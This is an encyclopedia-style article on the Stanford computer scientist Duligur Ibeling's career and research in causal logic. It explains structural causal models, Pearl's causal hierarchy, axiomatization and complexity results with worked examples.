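# Duligur Ibeling: career and research on causal reasoning

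## Education, research groups and publication record

Duligur Ibeling is a computer scientist at Stanford University who works on the logic of cause and effect. Ibeling mostly studies which conclusions about causes follow from given data and assumptions, and how much computation it takes to reach them. The work is theoretical. Ibeling and co-authors define a formal language for causal claims, specify when a claim in it is true, and prove theorems about the language as a whole. Nearly all of the work is joint, most of it with the Stanford philosopher Thomas Icard. It connects most directly to AI research in a 2025 paper on what makes an explanation of a neural network's internal computations faithful to the network.

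### Degree and current post

Ibeling earned a PhD in computer science at Stanford with the thesis *Probabilistic causal logics: axiomatization, expressivity, complexity* (2024). The supervisors were Clark Barrett, a research professor of computer science, and Icard, who holds a chair in philosophy and a courtesy appointment in computer science. Barrett directs Centaur, a Stanford group that works on automated reasoning, the use of software to settle logical questions. The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt was the third member of the committee. Neither Stanford's catalogue entry for the thesis nor its staff pages list Ibeling's earlier education.

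After the degree, Ibeling stayed at Stanford but changed departments. In May 2026, Stanford University's *Postdocs* page for philosophy listed Ibeling as a postdoctoral fellow under "Suppes Center and Logical Dynamics". Icard sponsors the post, according to the university's *Thomas Icard* profile. Stanford's *People* page for Centaur did not list Ibeling in June 2026, which fits a post in philosophy. The omission is weak evidence by itself, because the page still listed Icard at the lower rank of associate professor and so may be out of date.

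### Causal models and the three levels of causal question

Almost all of the thesis concerns structural causal models. A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed by a function of other variables and random background factors.

Suppose a person has a deadline on half of all mornings, and drinks coffee late in the evening before each deadline and at no other time. A deadline always ruins the night's sleep. Late coffee also ruins it, but only on evenings when the person is sensitive to caffeine, which is half of all evenings, regardless of deadlines. Let D stand for the deadline, C for the coffee, S for a bad night's sleep and U for the sensitivity, each either 1 (yes) or 0 (no). Two fair coin tosses determine D and U, and functions determine the other two variables: C = D, and S = 1 if D = 1 or if both C and U are 1.

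Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory of causation, sorted causal questions into three levels called the causal hierarchy. The lowest level, association, covers what an observer could learn by watching. A diary of these evenings would show a bad night after every coffee and a good night after every evening without one, so coffee would seem to fully explain the bad nights. In symbols, P(S=1 | C=1) = 1 and P(S=1 | C=0) = 0.

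The next level is intervention, which means setting a variable to a value by replacing the function that normally computes it. Intervening on coffee, written do(C=1) or do(C=0), replaces the function C = D with a constant and leaves every other function unchanged. Under do(C=1), the person drinks coffee every evening and sleeps badly on three nights in four: all the deadline nights, and the half of the remaining nights when U = 1. Under do(C=0), the person sleeps badly only on the deadline nights, which are two in four. Coffee therefore raises the rate of bad nights from 50% to 75%, a much smaller effect than the diary suggests. The deadline causes both the coffee and the bad sleep, so the diary alone can't be used to separate coffee's effect from the deadline's.

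Counterfactuals are at the top. A counterfactual states what would have happened under an intervention, given what did happen. Suppose the person drank coffee last night and slept badly, and the question is whether they would have slept better without it. The coffee implies that there was a deadline, so the calculation keeps the deadline, sets C to 0 and recomputes S, which still gives a bad night. Coffee worsens this person's sleep on average, but it has made no difference on any evening when they actually drank it. Someone deciding on a coffee policy needs the interventional answer, while assigning blame for last night requires the counterfactual one.

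In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that takes the values of all the variables and returns a value for that variable. A variable Y is a parent of X if changing Y alone can change what the mechanism for X returns. A hard intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant function. Geiger and colleagues leave out probability because the neural networks they study are deterministic. The thesis needs probability, and the usual way to add it is through random background factors. When no variable depends on itself through a loop, the model has exactly one solution for each setting of these factors. A probability distribution over the factors therefore determines the probability of every outcome, before and after any intervention.

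The coffee example gave the functions, but a scientist usually has only the diary, or at best the diary and a few experiments. Many different sets of functions could have produced the same entries. Much of Ibeling's work concerns how far evidence from one level settles questions at the level above.

*Probabilistic Reasoning Across the Causal Hierarchy* (Ibeling and Icard, 2020) defines a formal language for each of the three levels. The associational language can express ordinary reasoning with probabilities, including conditional independence and Bayesian inference. The interventional language can also encode the do-calculus, Pearl's rules for working out the effects of interventions from observed data when the causal structure is known. "Under do(C=0), half the nights are bad" is a sentence of this language. The counterfactual language can also express claims about outcomes under an intervention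 that did not take place, such as whether last night would have been bad without the coffee. Each language can express strictly more than the one below it.

### What an axiomatization provides

The first word of the thesis subtitle refers to axiomatization, a standard goal in logic. An axiomatization is a list of axioms and rules from which one can derive exactly the valid statements of a formal language, meaning those that hold in every model. "If someone sets the coffee to none, there is no coffee" is valid because it follows from the definition of an intervention. "Coffee raises the chance of a bad night" holds in the model above but is not valid, because it fails in a model of someone immune to caffeine.

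"Exactly" means that the axioms are both sound (nothing invalid follows from them) and complete (everything valid follows from them). Completeness is normally harder to prove, because the proof has to show that every statement that does not follow from the axioms is false in some model. Completeness guarantees that the axioms imply every general principle of causal reasoning that the language can express. If a causal conclusion does not follow from the axioms and a researcher's stated assumptions, the researcher needs another assumption to derive it.

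*Probabilistic causal logics* contains several such results. Ibeling begins with languages for probability alone, then axiomatizes a probability-free logic of interventions on deterministic models, and then combines the two, axiomatizing each level of the hierarchy. The last part covers assumptions that scientists add in practice. They often state these assumptions by drawing a causal graph, whose arrows show which variables may influence which others. The thesis gives a complete axiomatization of the counterfactual language for the models of any graph that meets certain restrictions. Ibeling also axiomatizes the potential outcomes framework, or Rubin causal model, whose basic notion is the outcome each unit would have under each treatment. The subtitle also mentions expressivity, which concerns the claims a language can state, and complexity, which concerns how much computation it takes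 to decide whether those claims can be true.

### CVC4 and Marabou

Ibeling's work on two pieces of software early in the doctorate reflects Barrett's part in the supervision. One of them, CVC4, was a solver for "satisfiability modulo theories" (SMT). A user supplies a formula about numbers, arrays or similar objects, and the solver looks for values that make it true or establishes that none exist. For example, no whole numbers satisfy both x > y and y > x − 1, because no whole number lies strictly between x − 1 and x, but if fractions are allowed, x = 1 and y = ½ satisfy both. The "theory" is the background mathematics on which the answer depends, here that of whole numbers or of fractions. According to dblp's *Duligur Ibeling* page, eleven people, including Ibeling and Barrett, wrote the description of CVC4's entry in the 2018 SMT Competition, a contest between such solvers.

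Marabou, which thirteen authors led by Guy Katz presented in 2019, applies similar methods to neural networks. The user supplies a trained network and a property it should have, for example that no change below a certain size to a given photograph will alter the label the network assigns to it. The program writes the network as a system of constraints, adds the opposite of the property, and searches for a solution, which would be a specific input for which the network violates the property. If there is no solution, the property holds for every input in the range. Testing could not establish this, because there may be infinitely many inputs. The search is difficult because of the number of cases. A typical unit in such a network outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input on unchanged when it is positive, so a network with n of these units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations, and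 a usable tool has to avoid examining most of them.

Both projects continued after Ibeling's involvement ended. cvc5 succeeded CVC4, and a second major version of Marabou appeared in 2024. Aina Niemetz and Mathias Preiner, who worked on CVC4, were senior research scientists at Centaur in June 2026.

It is hard to tell how much Ibeling contributed to either tool. Ibeling is listed third on the Marabou paper, but the nine names after Katz are in alphabetical order, from Huang to Zeljic, followed by three senior researchers. The connection in subject to the later work is clearer. CVC4 decides whether anything could make a given formula true. Logicians call this the satisfiability problem, and in the thesis, Ibeling studies how hard it becomes when the formulas are about probabilities and causes.

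### Publications, 2018 to 2025

Ibeling has thirteen papers from these years, not counting the thesis. The table draws on dblp (which lists papers up to December 2024), ML Anthology's *Ibeling, Duligur* page, and, for the 2025 article on summation operators, PhilPeople. It lists each paper under the year of its final publication and shortens long titles.

| Year | Paper | Where it appeared | Co-authors |
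|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* | Workshop on probabilistic logic programming | None |
| 2018 | *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models* | IJCAI (AI conference) | Icard |
| 2018 | *CVC4 at the SMT Competition 2018* | Preprint | Barrett and nine others |
| 2019 | *The Marabou Framework* | CAV (verification conference) | Katz, Barrett and ten others |
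| 2019 | *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* | UAI (AI conference) | Icard |
| 2020 | *Probabilistic Reasoning Across the Causal Hierarchy* | AAAI (AI conference) | Icard |
| 2021 | *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* | NeurIPS (machine learning conference) | Icard |
| 2022 | *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* | Chapter in *Probabilistic and Causal Inference* | Bareinboim, Correa, Icard |
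| 2023 | *Comparing Causal Frameworks* | NeurIPS | Icard |
| 2024 | *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?* | *Review of Symbolic Logic* | Mossé, Icard |
| 2024 | *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* | *Annals of Pure and Applied Logic* | Icard, Mierzewski, Mossé |
| 2025 | *On Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning with Summation Operators* | *Journal of Logic and Computation* | Icard, Mossé |
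| 2025 | *Causal Abstraction* | *Journal of Machine Learning Research* | Geiger, Goodman, Potts, Icard and six others |

The papers in the table include work on causal logic from the beginning. Ibeling and Icard posted their first joint paper on conditional logic in May 2018, a month before the CVC4 description came out, and Ibeling's one solo paper, also on causal models, followed in July. Ibeling also published on verification for about two years, and the most recent work in the table is on interpretability.

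His causal work progresses more steadily. The two 2018 papers use simulation programs as causal models. By 2020 he is writing about the causal hierarchy and its three languages, and the 2021 and 2022 papers examine what evidence at one level leaves undecided at the next. The articles with Milan Mossé are largely about computational complexity, and the 2023 paper compares structural causal models with potential outcomes. The thesis returns to all of these subjects, but its abstract does not mention neural networks, Marabou or interpretability.

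The shift from AI conferences to logic journals around 2024 partly reflects the slower pace of journals. Mossé, Ibeling and Icard posted *Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?* as a preprint in November 2021, more than two years before the *Review of Symbolic Logic* printed it.

Ibeling wrote ten of the thirteen papers with Icard, far more than with anyone else, and five of those have no other co-author. Mossé co-authored three papers and Barrett two, both on the software. Barrett co-supervised a thesis on causation but did not co-author any of the causal papers.

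Atticus Geiger, Noah Goodman and Christopher Potts appear in Ibeling's publication record only once, on *Causal Abstraction*. The paper has eleven authors, and the journal received it in January 2023 and published it in May 2025. It is unclear from these dates when each author joined, so Ibeling may not yet have been working on interpretability in early 2023. Ibeling's affiliation on the paper is Stanford University. Ibeling is listed second, and because the names are not in alphabetical order this time, that position usually signals a substantial share of the work, though the corresponding authors are Geiger and Icard. Icard is also the only one of the ten co-authors with whom Ibeling had published causal theory before. Another co-author, Zhengxuan Wu, is not the Haoze Wu of the Marabou paper, and the two papers share no author except Ibeling.

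## Proofs that causal conclusions need assumptions

Ibeling's first papers on causation, from 2018, are about sentences of the form "if X were so, Y would be so". There were already two main ways to decide whether such a sentence is true. The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis looked at the situations in which X holds that are most normal, or most like the actual one, and asked whether Y holds there. Pearl intervened on a structural causal model and solved the altered equations. In *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, Ibeling and Icard (2018) proposed running a program that simulates the situation, holding X true throughout, and checking whether Y is true when the program stops. AI researchers already build many such simulators, including generative neural networks, and can often run them without understanding how they work inside.

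### Conditionals about a running program

The program is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each square of the tape holds the value of one variable, 0 or 1. An intervention writes the chosen values into the chosen squares, then runs the program while blocking every attempt to overwrite them. The conditional is true if every run that halts ends with Y true.

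In *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models*, Ibeling (2018) added chance by giving the program a second tape of fair coin flips. Any given sequence of flips determines what the program does under every intervention, so each conditional is either true or false for that sequence. The conditional's probability is the probability of getting flips that make it true. Suppose a program writes 1 into Y if X is 1 and the first flip is heads. Then "If X were 1, Y would be 1" has probability 1/2, even if X is always 0 when nobody intervenes. The definition also covers combinations such as "Y would be 1 if X were 1, and 0 if X were 0", which nobody could verify from a single run.

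Reading conditionals this way breaks cautious monotonicity, a principle that holds in structural models and in Lewis's framework. Under this principle, if B and C would both be true given A, then C would be true given A and B. Ibeling and Icard's counterexample involves three neighbors. If Alf were in trouble, Bea and Cam would each look to see whether the other was already helping, find nobody there, and set off without checking again, so both would help. But if Alf were in trouble and Bea were already on the way, Cam would see this and stay at home. Holding "Bea helps" at 1 from the start of the run changes what the program reads when it reaches Cam's decision.

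One objection is that the example is ambiguous about time, and that separate variables for "Bea is helping at nine" and "Bea is helping at ten past" would remove the problem. Ibeling and Icard accept this but think it too strict to always require explicit times, especially for programs whose inner workings nobody understands. An image generator asked for a cityscape might draw clouds and a blue sky, but leave out the clouds when asked for a cityscape with a blue sky. This behavior is a good reason to want a logic of what such programs do, but a weaker reason to call the results causal claims.

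The logic that remains is very weak. Beyond ordinary propositional reasoning, only two principles hold for all programs. Whatever an intervention holds true is true at the end, and whatever follows logically from the results of an intervention is also a result of it. Programs that make no arbitrary choices and programs that always halt each obey one more axiom. So few principles hold because, as the completeness proof shows, a program can detect an intervention on a variable by trying to change the variable and checking whether the change took effect. A programmer can therefore write a separate branch for each intervention, and the outcomes of different interventions need not be related.

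### When programs and structural models agree

In *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*, Ibeling and Icard (2019) identified a class of programs that behave like structural causal models. These programs write each variable only once and give every variable a value under any computable intervention. Holding a variable at the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else, a condition that rules out the program about Alf's neighbors. The variables also have a time order in which each one influences only later ones.

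For every such program, there is a structural model with computable functions that gives the same values under every computable intervention, and vice versa. A program built from the equations computes each variable after the ones it depends on. To recover the equation for X from a program, one fixes all the other variables, runs the program until it writes X, and records the value. Cautious monotonicity is valid again for this class, and so is an axiom that forbids loops of influence. Adding these two to the earlier axioms gives a complete list.

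The "open universe" of the title refers to models with infinitely many variables. For example, a radar operator sees blips and does not know how many aircraft produced them, but may still want to know whether two aircraft would have been dangerously close if there had been five more. A model with a fixed, finite list of aircraft has no variables for the extra five.

### A language for each level

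The three languages that Ibeling and Icard defined in 2020 describe structural models with probabilities. Each sample formula below is true in the coffee example, where C is late coffee and S is a bad night's sleep.

| Level | Sample formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Association | P(C=1 and S=1) = P(C=1) | Every night with coffee is a bad night |
| Intervention | P(S=1 under do(C=1)) = 3/4 | With coffee every evening, three nights in four would be bad |
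| Counterfactual | P(S=1 under do(C=1), and S=0 under do(C=0)) = 1/4 | On one night in four, sleep would be bad with coffee and good without it |

The counterfactual formula gives the probability that two conditionals are true of the same night. The intervention language cannot express this, because each of its probabilities concerns a single intervention. In all three languages, formulas can add and multiply probabilities, compare the results, and combine the comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". Multiplication allows them to express independence, as in P(X=1 and Y=1) = P(X=1) × P(Y=1).

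The counterfactual language has three kinds of axioms. Some are the usual rules of probability, including the rule that logically equivalent statements have equal probability. Sixteen cover arithmetic with polynomials. Under the one causal axiom, if X has some chance of making a difference to Y, directly or through a chain of other variables, then Y has no chance of making a difference to X. Ibeling and Icard proved that the axioms for each language are complete, which was new even for the language of association. Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern and Nimrod Megiddo had studied a logic of this kind in 1990 without finding axioms for it, and a later axiomatization by other logicians needed a rule with infinitely many premises.

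The proof turns a formula into a finite system of polynomial equations and inequalities whose unknowns are probabilities. By a theorem of algebra, either the system has a solution, which gives a model that makes the formula true, or an algebraic identity shows that it has none. In the second case, a contradiction can be derived from the formula using the axioms. Completeness holds only for finite sets of assumptions.

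### Two pairs of coin models

One fair coin, U, is enough to show that observations can leave a causal question open. In one model, the coin determines X and Y copies X (X = U, Y = X). In the other, the coin determines Y and X copies Y (Y = U, X = Y). In both models, X and Y are both 1 half the time and both 0 half the time, so observations alone can't show which model is correct. An experiment that sets X to 1, written do(X=1), can distinguish them. The probability that Y=1 is then 1 in the first model, because Y copies X, but 1/2 in the second, because Y still depends on the coin. Ibeling and Icard used this pair to prove that the language of intervention can express more than the language of association.

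Even experiments cannot distinguish the two models in the second pair. The pair is a variant of an example in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2020), which Elias Bareinboim and Juan Correa of Columbia University wrote with Ibeling and Icard. Let X and V be independent fair coins. X=1 means that a patient receives a treatment, Y=1 means that the patient survives, and nobody observes V. In the no-effect model, Y = V. In the mixed-effect model, Y = X xor V, which is 1 when X and V differ and 0 when they match.

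| V | No-effect model (Y = V) | Mixed-effect model (Y = X xor V) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dies either way | Survives only if treated |
| 1 | Survives either way | Survives only if untreated |

In both models, half of the treated patients survive and half of the untreated patients survive, whether the researcher only observes the treatment or assigns it. A randomized trial of any size would find no average effect. If a patient went untreated and died (X=0 and Y=0), V must have been 0 in both models. The chance that this patient would have survived with treatment is 0 in the no-effect model and 1 in the mixed-effect model. A court deciding whether withholding the treatment caused the death would therefore reach opposite conclusions under the two models, even though no trial can distinguish them.

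If V were a gene that doctors could test for, a trial that reported results separately for each version of the gene would distinguish the models. The example therefore depends on which variables the researcher can observe. But each patient's response may also depend on something nobody has measured, and then even this trial would leave some models indistinguishable.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

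The causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues proved, states that the levels remain distinct in almost every structural causal model, so the two pairs of coin models are not isolated exceptions. The levels are distinct in a given model when no higher level "collapses" to a lower one. A higher level collapses if every model that agrees with the given model on all lower-level facts also agrees with it on all higher-level facts.

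The theorem covers models with a finite list of observed variables, each with finitely many possible values. Bareinboim and colleagues represent each model as a point in a space whose coordinates are probabilities, and models that give the same answers to all counterfactual questions share a point. "Almost every" means that the points at which any collapse occurs have zero volume in this space. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the space therefore has zero probability of having a collapse. Models with a collapse still exist, just as a square contains lines even though a line has no area.

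Associations in observed data never determine the effects of all interventions, whatever the model. If the variables in a model influence one another, a second model can produce the same observations through a hidden common cause, with no influence among the observed variables. If they do not influence one another, a second model can add an influence without changing the observations.

In some models, the results of interventions do determine the counterfactuals. One example is the model X = U, Y = X, where Y is always 1 under do(X=1) and always 0 under do(X=0), so every individual case must respond in the same way. The patient example shows why such models are rare. Starting from the no-effect model, take 5% of all patients from those who survive either way and 5% from those who die either way. Let half of these patients survive only if treated and the other half only if untreated. Survival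 is still 50% in both arms of the trial, but some patients' lives now depend on the treatment. When a coin toss decides who is treated, such a change is possible unless the survival rate in one arm is exactly 0% or exactly 100%. Models that satisfy an exact equality like that take up no volume in the space of models.

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright had already summarized the general idea as "no causes in, no causes out", and statisticians accept it too. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, start their review of the field from the premise that causal inference needs assumptions beyond those of associational analysis. The theorem shows that such assumptions are almost always needed. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends it to simplified models of more detailed systems, where a match at one level almost never guarantees a match at the next.

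It is easy to read too much into the theorem, because a collapse requires the lower level to determine the answer to every question at the higher level. A model has no collapse even if experiments determine the answers to 99 out of 100 counterfactual questions. Experiments can also narrow down an answer without determining it exactly. If 75% of treated patients and 50% of untreated patients survive in a large randomized trial, the treatment must save at least 25% of patients, whatever the underlying functions are.

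### Why experiments cannot confirm the missing assumptions

*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves that no test can establish that the true model is one of the theorem's exceptions, so a researcher can't get around the theorem by assuming this and then testing the assumption. The paper replaces volume with topology, the mathematics of nearness, partly because critics object that "measure zero" results depend on the choice of measure. The topological version also covers models with infinitely many variables.

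They call a hypothesis verifiable if there is a series of statistical tests, one for each sample size, with two properties. If the hypothesis is true, the chance of accepting it approaches 100% as data accumulate. If it is false, the chance of accepting it stays below a fixed bound at every sample size. For example, "this coin is biased" is verifiable because enough tosses will reveal any bias, but "this coin is exactly fair" is not, because a long run of tosses from a fair coin also fits a coin with a tiny bias.

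Earlier work had shown that the verifiable hypotheses about observed data are exactly the open ones. A hypothesis is open if, whenever it is true of one set of probabilities, it is also true of every set close enough to that one. Ibeling and Icard extended this result to experimental data. To make the learner's task as easy as possible, they assumed that the learner receives a result from every conceivable experiment at every step.

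The theorem concerns meager sets. A set is nowhere dense if every open region contains a smaller open region that misses the set. A line on a sheet of paper is nowhere dense, since any patch of the paper contains a smaller patch clear of the line. A meager set is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. In the spaces that Ibeling and Icard study, a meager set never contains an open region. They proved that the experimental results that would settle all counterfactuals form a meager set, so no verifiable hypothesis can guarantee that the true results belong to it. This holds even when the time order of all the variables is known.

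An assumption can also go beyond what experiments measure. Assuming that the treatment never harms anyone would settle the case of the patient who died, because this is true in the no-effect model and false in the mixed-effect model. But the two models produce identical trial results, so no trial could verify this assumption.

Unverifiable assumptions may still be refutable. The assumption that every treated patient survives would determine the counterfactuals in the trial, and a single death among treated patients would refute it. No number of survivors could establish it, because the same result would also be consistent with a survival rate just below 100%.

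In the abstract, Ibeling and Icard describe assumptions that license causal inference as unverifiable in general, but the formal corollary covers only inferences from experiments to arbitrary counterfactuals. When an assumption is used to predict the effect of an intervention from observations, a researcher who can carry out the intervention can check the prediction. Passive data alone can't confirm such an assumption, because the assumption has to exclude models that fit the data equally well but imply different effects.

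### How a causal graph makes an effect computable

Researchers often succeed in inferring causes from observational data by adding assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore point out that the theorem does not make causal inference impossible. Much of the chapter is about one way to add assumptions, the causal graph, in which leaving out an arrow from one variable to another amounts to claiming that the first has no direct influence on the second.

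One of their examples is an invented population in which 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. The drug actually lowers survival, since only 25% would survive if everyone took it and 40% would if nobody did. It looks beneficial in the records because doctors give it to 90% of patients with hypertension and 10% of the rest, and in this population everyone with hypertension also has a natural resistance to the disease, which the records do not show.

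Suppose a researcher has only the records and a graph. The graph has arrows from hypertension to the drug and from the drug to survival, and it allows for a hidden common cause of hypertension and survival. It has no hidden common cause of the drug and survival. Among patients with the same hypertension status, those who took the drug are then comparable to those who did not. The researcher can find the survival rate in each group and average the rates according to the size of the groups, which statisticians call adjustment. With X for the drug, Y for survival and Z for hypertension, the formula is

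P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = Σ_z P(Y=1 | X=1, Z=z) × P(Z=z).

| | Share of patients | Survival with drug | Survival without drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
| No hypertension | 76.25% | 1.6% | 30.7% |
| Adjusted average | | 25% | 40% |

The adjusted averages match the true effects of treating everyone and treating nobody, and the calculation uses only the records and the graph. If doctors had also based their prescriptions on unrecorded signs of resistance, the same calculation could give a wrong answer, and nothing in the records would show the error. The data must also include the comparisons that the adjustment needs. In the coffee example, adjusting for deadlines would require some evenings with coffee and no deadline, and the diary has none.

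Ibeling and Icard used their axioms to derive a less obvious formula, originally due to Pearl. Suppose that smoking (X) causes cancer (Y) only through tar in the lungs (Z), and that an unmeasured factor influences both smoking and cancer but not tar. Adjusting for the factor is impossible because nobody has measured it. The graph nevertheless justifies five equations, such as the one that equates the chance of tar under an intervention on smoking with the chance of tar among people observed to smoke. From these equations, the axioms yield

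P(Y=y | do(X=x*)) = Σ_z P(Z=z | X=x*) × Σ_x P(Y=y | X=x, Z=z) × P(X=x).

The right-hand side contains only observed frequencies and combines the effect of smoking on tar with the effect of tar on cancer. Because the derivation lists the five equations as premises, a critic can see which claims to dispute.

Knowing the causal graph is sometimes not enough to compute an effect from observational data. If X influences Y and a hidden factor influences both, with no other variables measured, the effect may be impossible to compute. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models with this graph and identical observational data, but the probability that Y=1 under do(X=1) is 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other. A researcher in this position has to run an experiment, measure more variables or make stronger assumptions. Ibeling and Icard cite a known result that observational data identify the whole model if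 the functions are linear, the random factors do not follow a bell curve, and there are no hidden common causes. However, the last assumption excludes the hidden factor that caused the difficulty.

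## How hard causal reasoning is to compute

Once a researcher has written down the data and assumptions, whether a causal conclusion follows from them is a question of logic. It follows exactly when no model makes the data and assumptions true and the conclusion false. A program that can determine whether any model makes a formula true (the satisfiability problem) could therefore also check causal inferences.

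Suppose a hospital's records show that treated patients recover less often than untreated ones, and someone concludes that the treatment does not help. With X for treatment and Y for recovery, the conclusion follows unless some model satisfies both of these conditions:

P(Y=1 under do(X=1)) > P(Y=1 under do(X=0))

P(Y=1 | X=1) < P(Y=1 | X=0)

Two independent fair coins, U and V, are enough to build such a model. U = 1 means the illness is mild, and V = 1 means the patient would respond to treatment. Doctors treat only the severe cases, so X = 1 − U. Mild cases always recover, while severe cases recover only if treated and responsive, so Y = 1 if U = 1 or if X and V are both 1.

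| | Treatment (X=1) | No treatment (X=0) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate in the records | 1/2 | 1 |
| Recovery rate under intervention | 3/4 | 1/2 |

The untreated patients in the records are all mild cases, so they all recover. The treated patients are all severe cases, and half of them respond. If everyone were treated, those responders would recover along with the mild cases, who recover anyway. The formula is therefore satisfiable, and the hospital's records do not show that the treatment is useless.

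### Two complexity classes

Checking the coin model takes a few lines of arithmetic, but finding it could mean searching through a huge number of candidates. Many problems are like this. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a certificate, which is evidence that a computer can check in a number of steps that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. One example is Boolean satisfiability, which asks whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to the letters in a logical formula makes the formula true, and any assignment that does so is a certificate.

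A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it. Boolean satisfiability is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

The second class, written ∃ℝ, is defined by the existential theory of the reals, the problem of deciding whether some real numbers satisfy a given set of polynomial equations and inequalities. For example, "x > 1 and x² = x + 1" has a solution, the golden ratio. ∃ℝ contains every problem that can be efficiently translated into this one. One of its complete problems is deciding whether any choice of weights brings a neural network's total error on its training data below a given threshold. ∃ℝ includes all of NP, and researchers conjecture that it is strictly harder. It lies within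 PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

### Translating a causal formula into a probabilistic one

*Is Causal Reasoning Harder than Probabilistic Reasoning?* (Mossé, Ibeling and Icard, 2021) compares languages that describe only probabilities with languages that also describe interventions and counterfactuals. One could reasonably expect the causal languages to be harder, because combining two logics can greatly increase complexity. For example, logics of knowledge and of time are each fairly easy to compute with, but some combinations of them are undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers every question correctly.

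They translated causal formulas into purely probabilistic ones to prove that causal languages are no harder. To illustrate this with the hospital example, suppose also that doctors treat exactly half of the patients, as in the coin model. This avoids conditional probabilities, so the condition on the records becomes P(X=1 and Y=1) < P(X=0 and Y=1).

The translation begins with complete descriptions of how a patient could behave, each giving the value of every variable under no intervention and under every intervention in the formula. Here there are three settings (no intervention, do(X=1) and do(X=0)) and two variables with two values each, which makes 2⁶ = 64 descriptions. Using only the interventions in the formula keeps each description short, because n two-valued variables allow 3ⁿ interventions, with each variable set to 0, set to 1 or left alone.

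The next step is to guess the causal order of the variables, here X before Y. Only eight of the 64 descriptions are consistent with both this order and the definition of an intervention. For example, X must be 1 under do(X=1), and Y must have the same value in any two settings that give X the same value.

A second guess is a short list of descriptions to receive positive probability. Each probability in the formula is a sum of the probabilities of descriptions, so the formula yields a system of linear equations. By a fact of linear algebra, if such a system has a solution without negative numbers, it has one with no more nonzero unknowns than equations. The list therefore never needs to be longer than the formula. In this case three descriptions are enough, and they match the patients in the coin model.

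| Description | X with no intervention | Y under do(X=1) | Y under do(X=0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (mild) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B (severe, responds) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C (severe, does not respond) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Finally, each causal probability is replaced by the probability of the descriptions that make it true. Y is 1 under do(X=1) in A and B, for example, so P(Y=1 under do(X=1)) becomes P(A or B). The whole formula turns into three conditions:

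P(A or B) > P(A), P(B or C) = P(A), P(B) < P(A)

The remaining conditions don't involve causation. A, B and C could be the colors of balls in an urn, as long as every ball has exactly one color. Probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 satisfy the conditions. The corresponding causal model has a random background factor that chooses A, B or C with these probabilities, and the chosen description determines the functions for X and Y.

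A causal formula is satisfiable exactly when at least one pair of guesses leads to a satisfiable probabilistic formula. The guesses are short and easy to check, so they can be part of a certificate for either NP or ∃ℝ. Satisfiability for each causal language is therefore in the same class as satisfiability for its probabilistic counterpart. It is also at least as hard, because every probabilistic formula is a formula of the causal language.

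This result is compatible with the greater expressive power of causal languages because the translation does not preserve meaning. A statement about medicine can become one about colored balls, as long as the new statement is satisfiable exactly when the original is. In *Probabilistic causal logics*, Ibeling calls this result a "collapse" of the hierarchy in complexity, which is different from the kind of collapse that the causal hierarchy theorem concerns.

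### Why multiplication makes the problem harder

In *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023), Ibeling, Icard and colleagues found that the difficulty of reasoning in a range of probabilistic languages depends on the arithmetic each language can express. Reasoning is NP-complete in languages that can express at most addition, which Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo had already shown for the basic cases. It becomes complete for ∃ℝ when a language can also express multiplication, even indirectly. Mossé, Ibeling and Icard's translation extends both results to causal languages.

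| | Formula | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | P(A) = P(not A) + P(not A) | P(A) = 2/3 |
| Multiplication | P(A and B) = P(not both A and B), and P(A given B) = P(B) | P(B) = 1/√2 |

In the second formula, the first condition makes P(A and B) equal to 1/2. By the definition of conditional probability, P(A and B) is also P(A given B) × P(B), which equals P(B)² under the second condition. P(B) is therefore 1/√2, an irrational number that cannot be written exactly as a fraction or a finite decimal. A satisfiable formula with only addition always has a model whose probabilities are fractions of manageable length, and these fractions can serve as the certificate that NP requires. With multiplication, even a rational solution can be too long to write down. If each of n probabilities is the square of the one before, starting from 1/2, the last has about 2ⁿ binary digits.

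A language can express multiplication without a multiplication sign. Independence is a claim about a product of probabilities, and Ibeling and colleagues show that a language with only independence and equality of probabilities is ∃ℝ-complete. Comparisons of conditional probabilities, such as "recovery is less likely given treatment than given no treatment", have the same effect. The original hospital formula therefore belongs to one of the harder languages, and assuming that half of the patients are treated moved it to an easier one.

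A language that seems simpler can also be harder to axiomatize. If formulas can only compare the probabilities of two events, no finite list of axioms added to the basic rules of probability is complete. If formulas can also add probabilities, a short list of axioms is complete, and the satisfiability problem remains NP-complete.

### Summation signs and undecidability

The languages described so far have no summation sign, although the formulas researchers use to compute causal effects rely on it heavily. When each variable has a fixed, finite range, adding the sign doesn't let a language express anything new, because every sum can be written out term by term. But a sum over 30 two-valued variables has more than a billion terms. Complexity is measured relative to the length of the input, so shortening the formula with a summation sign can make the problem harder.

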